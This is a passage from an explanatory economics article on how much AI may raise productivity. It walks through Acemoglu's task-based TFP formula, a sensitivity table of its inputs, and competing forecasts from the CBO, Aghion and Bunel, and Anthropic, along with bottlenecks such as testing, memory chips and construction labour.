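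AI's effect on profits also seems limited. In a survey that the consultancy McKinsey published in August 2026, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because companies tend to pass on a gain that all their competitors share as lower prices instead of keeping it as profit. But such widespread price cuts would show up in the productivity figures, where the effect of AI is still hard to find.

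Daly uses the example of a bank to show how a firm can use AI without changing much. Several lenders now use it to read loan documents but have left the rest of the process unchanged. If a loan takes twenty days, with two spent reading documents and the rest on valuations, signatures and waiting, instant reading cuts the total time by only 10%.

### Forecasts and their arithmetic

Economists who agree about most of this still produce forecasts that differ by a factor of ten or more. Many of them use the same formula, which applies Hulten's theorem to tasks instead of industries:

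TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI takes over or assists × average cost saving on those tasks

Daron Acemoglu put numbers into the formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He started from an estimate that AI could affect tasks worth 19.9% of the economy, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. He took 27% as the saving in labour costs by averaging two experiments, in which people who wrote with ChatGPT finished about 40% sooner and customer-service agents with an AI assistant solved 14% more problems an hour. Labour is a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. He lowered the ten-year gain to 0.53% because he expected later uses of AI to be harder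 than the ones in the experiments.

The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for lawmakers, similarly estimates about 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into Acemoglu's formula and got between 0.07 and 1.24 points a year, with a median of about 0.7. They also calculated that AI would add 0.8 points a year if it matched the American IT boom, and 1.3 if it matched the spread of electricity in Europe in the 1920s.

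Changing Acemoglu's inputs one at a time shows which of them matters.

| Inputs | Tasks affected | Cost saving | TFP growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's own | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.07 |
| Labour saving of 40% instead of 27% | 4.6% | 21.3% | 0.10 |
| AI pays off in every task it could affect | 19.9% | 14.4% | 0.28 |
| Both changes | 19.9% | 21.3% | 0.42 |
| Both changes, and AI can affect half of all tasks | 50% | 21.3% | 1.0 |

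Nearly all of the gap comes from how many tasks AI reaches. The saving per task matters little, since even the better of the two experimental results raises the forecast by only half. With a 40% saving in labour costs, reaching Aghion and Bunel's median would require AI to take on about a third of the economy's tasks, seven times as many as Acemoglu allows.

His figure of 23% is the weakest input. It comes from a study of computer vision, in which a firm had to pay for a system built for one job. The study's example is a small bakery whose staff spend 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating that would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. A language model needs much less tailoring, because the same model can draft the bakery's letters and do its accounts. Firms still have to connect it to their own records and check its work, and Soto and colleagues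 note that nobody can observe those costs directly.

The experiments are also old. They tested systems from 2022 or earlier, which could help write a paragraph or answer a customer's question. By late 2026 the strongest models often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. A forecast based on the older systems is therefore better read as an estimate of what they could have done than as a limit on what AI can do.

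Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got a much larger result from the same kind of formula in November 2025. It had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 Claude conversations would have taken without help, and found a typical time saving of about 80%. If such use spread through the whole economy over ten years, labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster, equivalent to about 1.1 points of TFP. Anthropic sells AI, and its estimate left out the time users spend checking answers elsewhere. When it later allowed for tasks that Claude got wrong, the estimate fell from 1.8 points to roughly 1. People also use AI for the tasks it is good at, so savings in these conversations will be larger than in work generally.

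Making and using IT contributed an extra 0.73 percentage points a year to growth in 1995–2004. AI would add far less than that under a forecast of 0.1 points a year, and slightly more under a forecast of 1 point.

### Tasks that earlier computers left to people

AI systems can now do much of the deciding that earlier software left to its users, and the case for the higher forecasts rests on this difference. In Jones and Tonetti's terms, AI is moving from tasks that were already cheap to the weak links.

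Soto and colleagues cite the research group METR, which measures the length of software tasks by how long human experts need to complete them. The length at which AI models succeed half of the time has been doubling every several months. That success rate is far below what an employer would accept without supervision, so people have to check the results, and checking a long piece of work can take much of the time the AI saves. METR's tasks also have a clear right answer, unlike most office work.

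The other difference between the booms is that AI can do research itself. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that the chip industry had to increase its research effort by about 7% a year to keep chip density growing at a steady rate. A country can't keep that up for ever with human researchers, because it eventually runs out of suitable people. AI systems need only chips and electricity to do research, and they now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The forecasts in the table leave out faster invention because their formula covers only the cost of existing tasks, so they are all too low if AI makes research much more productive.

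Discovery is often only one stage of an invention, though. Suppose a drug takes four years to find and ten to test. An AI that found it instantly would cut the total from fourteen years to ten, but further progress in AI would save no more time until regulators and patients allowed faster trials. Software and mathematics don't need such trials, so AI research should produce results there first. That would repeat the old pattern of faster progress in computing than in physical technology, at least for some years.

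The AI boom has already run into its own physical limits. Soto and colleagues describe fast memory as a growing constraint. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it, along with about 70% of the world's ordinary working memory. Electricians and builders are also scarce, and although better software can speed up the design of a data centre, crews still have to pour the concrete and wire the building.

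Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity growth in the industries most exposed to AI rises above growth in the rest. A widening gap would be good evidence that AI is speeding up work done at a computer. Evidence that it is lifting the physical economy would have to come from gains on building sites and in factories, through better robots, new materials or cheaper energy. There is no sign of such gains in American manufacturing yet.
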